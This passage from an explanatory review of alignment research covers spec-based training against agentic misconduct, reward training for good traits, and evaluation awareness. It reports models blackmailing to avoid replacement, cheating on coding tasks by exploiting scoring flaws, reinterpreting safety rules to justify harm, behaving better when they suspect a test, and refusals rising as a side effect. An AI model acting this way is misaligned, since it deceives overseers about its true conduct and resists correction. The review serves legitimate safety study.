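Every factor in the product equals 1, so even a million paraphrases leave the ratio unchanged. Language models don't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the augmented loss is also the same for both values, so it doesn't push training toward either one. A developer can make training favour one value by adding an example where the two lead to different choices, such as a choice between a cheap imported cheese and an expensive American one. The other option is to change the starting ratio $P(v_1)/P(v_2)$, which the documents seem to do.

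The first option requires the developer to think of the competing values in advance. This is easy in the cheese example, but for a model that has always behaved well in chats, the competing values could include behaving well only when a user is watching or only when doing so has no downside for the model.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to agentic misalignment. Their spec explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the spec and then on single-question chats that follow it. The table compares this with fine-tuning on chats that include written reasoning about the spec.

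| Model | Misconduct before | Chats with written reasoning | Documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the chats alone came close to these results. With the documents, Qwen2.5 also needed only about one-fortieth as many chats to reduce misconduct to a given level. But with up to 80,000 training chats, written reasoning eventually worked about as well on Qwen3, and misconduct approached zero with either method. The documents may therefore matter most when good examples are scarce.

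The spec was also written with this kind of failure in mind. The model had to apply lessons from documents and short chats to long tasks with tools, which is a large change of situation. But those lessons concerned self-preservation, which is also what the test measures. The result shows less about failures that the people writing a spec have not foreseen.

A further comparison tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more of them. Three specs shared five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, about as long as the second, split the rules into many detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced misconduct, but explanations helped more with one error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, this error appeared 20% of the time with the plain rules, 12% with the subrules and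 2% with the explanations.

Three members of this team also contributed to *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two studies are not independent. But the newer methods worked on models from another company.

### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested a different approach to the same goal in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used reinforcement learning to reward fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, and each conversation had criteria for a good answer. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids a risky software update to the whole fleet.

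These conversations replaced 5% of an otherwise standard training mix. With the same amount of computing, the resulting model beat one trained on the standard mix on 44 of 53 outside evaluations. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The evaluations and the training conversations share almost no surface form. They may share something deeper, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, since an honest medical answer and an honest programming result both depend on not pretending, which is the kind of content a developer would want the model to learn.

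As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Varied situations were not enough without a reward for the right behaviour, just as good dilemmas were not enough for Claude without good replies.

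The improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The extra refusals do not explain all the gains, because the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions both models answered. It was also harder to steer towards harm. A prompt telling it to give bad medical advice lowered its average score by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model.

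The error bars reflect the choice of test questions and not variation between training runs, so some of the smaller gains may not recur in another run. The study used rewards, whereas Anthropic mostly used written examples and documents, so it does not replicate Anthropic's work. Still, a second developer has found that a small amount of training can improve a model's behavior in situations quite unlike those in the training data.

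### When the model recognises the test

All these results apply outside tests only if a model behaves the same way there. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better because of it. Training on scenarios that resemble a test could teach this directly. For example, it is an unusual coincidence for an email agent to discover both that it will be replaced and that an engineer is having an affair. After training on thousands of similar stories, a model could learn to associate such coincidences with good behaviour. This is one possible explanation for why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on the blackmail test but behaved worse elsewhere.

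Evaluation awareness has spread quickly among AI models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the research lab Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

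A simple formula shows what this does to a test score. Let $q$ be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, $r_s$ its rate of misconduct in those cases, and $r_u$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$R = q\,r_s + (1-q)\,r_u$$

Suppose a model suspects a test 95% of the time and its measured rate of misbehavior is 1%. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, then its rate when it doesn't suspect one is $r_u = 0.01 / 0.05 = 20\%$. If suspicion makes no difference, $r_u$ is 1%. We can't tell which is true from the measured rate alone.

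The same problem affects comparisons before and after training. A model that misbehaves in 22% of test cases and recognises none of them as tests could reach 1.1% without any improvement in its values, by learning to recognise 95% of them and behave well in those. A low misbehaviour rate is therefore weaker evidence of good values when the training data resembled the test. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas gives a model less opportunity to learn what the test looks like, which is another reason to prefer it.

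A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on the suspicion, so researchers need to measure whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this on two Anthropic models with a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. One version of the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

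The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. The model may also have taken the line as a hint about its instructions, since a developer who measures behaviour probably doesn't want shortcuts. Even so, Fable 5.2's behaviour depended heavily on a sentence that didn't change the task. The model exploited flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task, even though it had cheated only about 10% of the time across a set of such tasks. That low rate had at first made peralice wonder whether Anthropic had solved the problem.

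Tests that use real requests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Sixteen of OpenAI's 53 evaluations drew on actual use of its products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, whereas the figures imply a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The difference could arise partly because the model recognised the artificial tests. Real requests may also offer fewer opportunities for serious misconduct, which would leave less room to improve.

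A developer can also monitor models in ordinary use, where the models have less reason to suspect a test. But this is getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release testing indicates several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.
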